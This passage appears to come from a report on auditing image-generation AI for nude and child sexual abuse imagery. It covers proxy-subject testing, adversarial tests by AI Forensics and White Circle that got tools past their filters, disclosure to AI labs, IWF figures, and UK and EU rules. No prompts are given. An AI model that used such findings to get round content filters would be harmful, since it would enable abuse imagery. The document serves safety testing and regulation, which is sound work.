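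Researchers can design tests to avoid some legal and ethical problems. When AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face, it used an AI-generated picture instead of a real person's photograph. Seven of the tools produced a nude version. White Circle withheld its successful prompts and the forbidden pictures when it published its results. Infobae reports that it shared its findings with some AI laboratories through mutual contacts. Informal contacts are an unreliable way to report a weakness, but formal reports can also go unanswered. Mindgard received only an automated reply to its disclosure to OpenAI.

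Child sexual abuse imagery is harder to test for, since making it can be a crime even if the purpose is to test a filter. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* avoids this problem by using "child wearing glasses" as a legal and harmless substitute. The researchers tested whether removing pictures of children from the training data would prevent a model from generating them. They tried to get the filtered models to produce pictures of children wearing glasses and asked people to judge the results.

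Auditors can use a substitute subject, such as glasses, to test the general method, but not to establish whether a particular hosted service would produce illegal images. The service's filters may treat the two subjects very differently, since a filter for sexual content wouldn't be designed to block glasses.

The need for better tests is growing. Watson reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and helps remove child sexual abuse imagery, identified 6,310 AI-generated images that met the UK legal definition of such imagery in the first half of 2026, about 40% more than in all of 2025. IWF (2026) notes that AI-generated material is still a comparatively small share of what its analysts handle. The foundation wants developers to test models thoroughly for this kind of misuse before release.

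In November 2025, the UK government proposed a law change that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse images. An authorised tester could check for these images directly instead of using a proxy. To limit the danger, the tester would need secure equipment, a small, trained staff, and rules for deleting any illegal images. Other researchers could not repeat the test, so the public would have to rely on the tester's independence and on a clear account of how many requests it sent and how it graded the results.

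In the EU, a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery applies from 2 December 2026. Regulators checking a hosted service against such a ban could use an adversarial test like White Circle's to show that the service still produces forbidden images under attack. A sample of public posts can show part of what users make. To estimate how often all users succeed in making forbidden images, including those who never publish the results, regulators would need a random sample of the provider's records and people to grade it.
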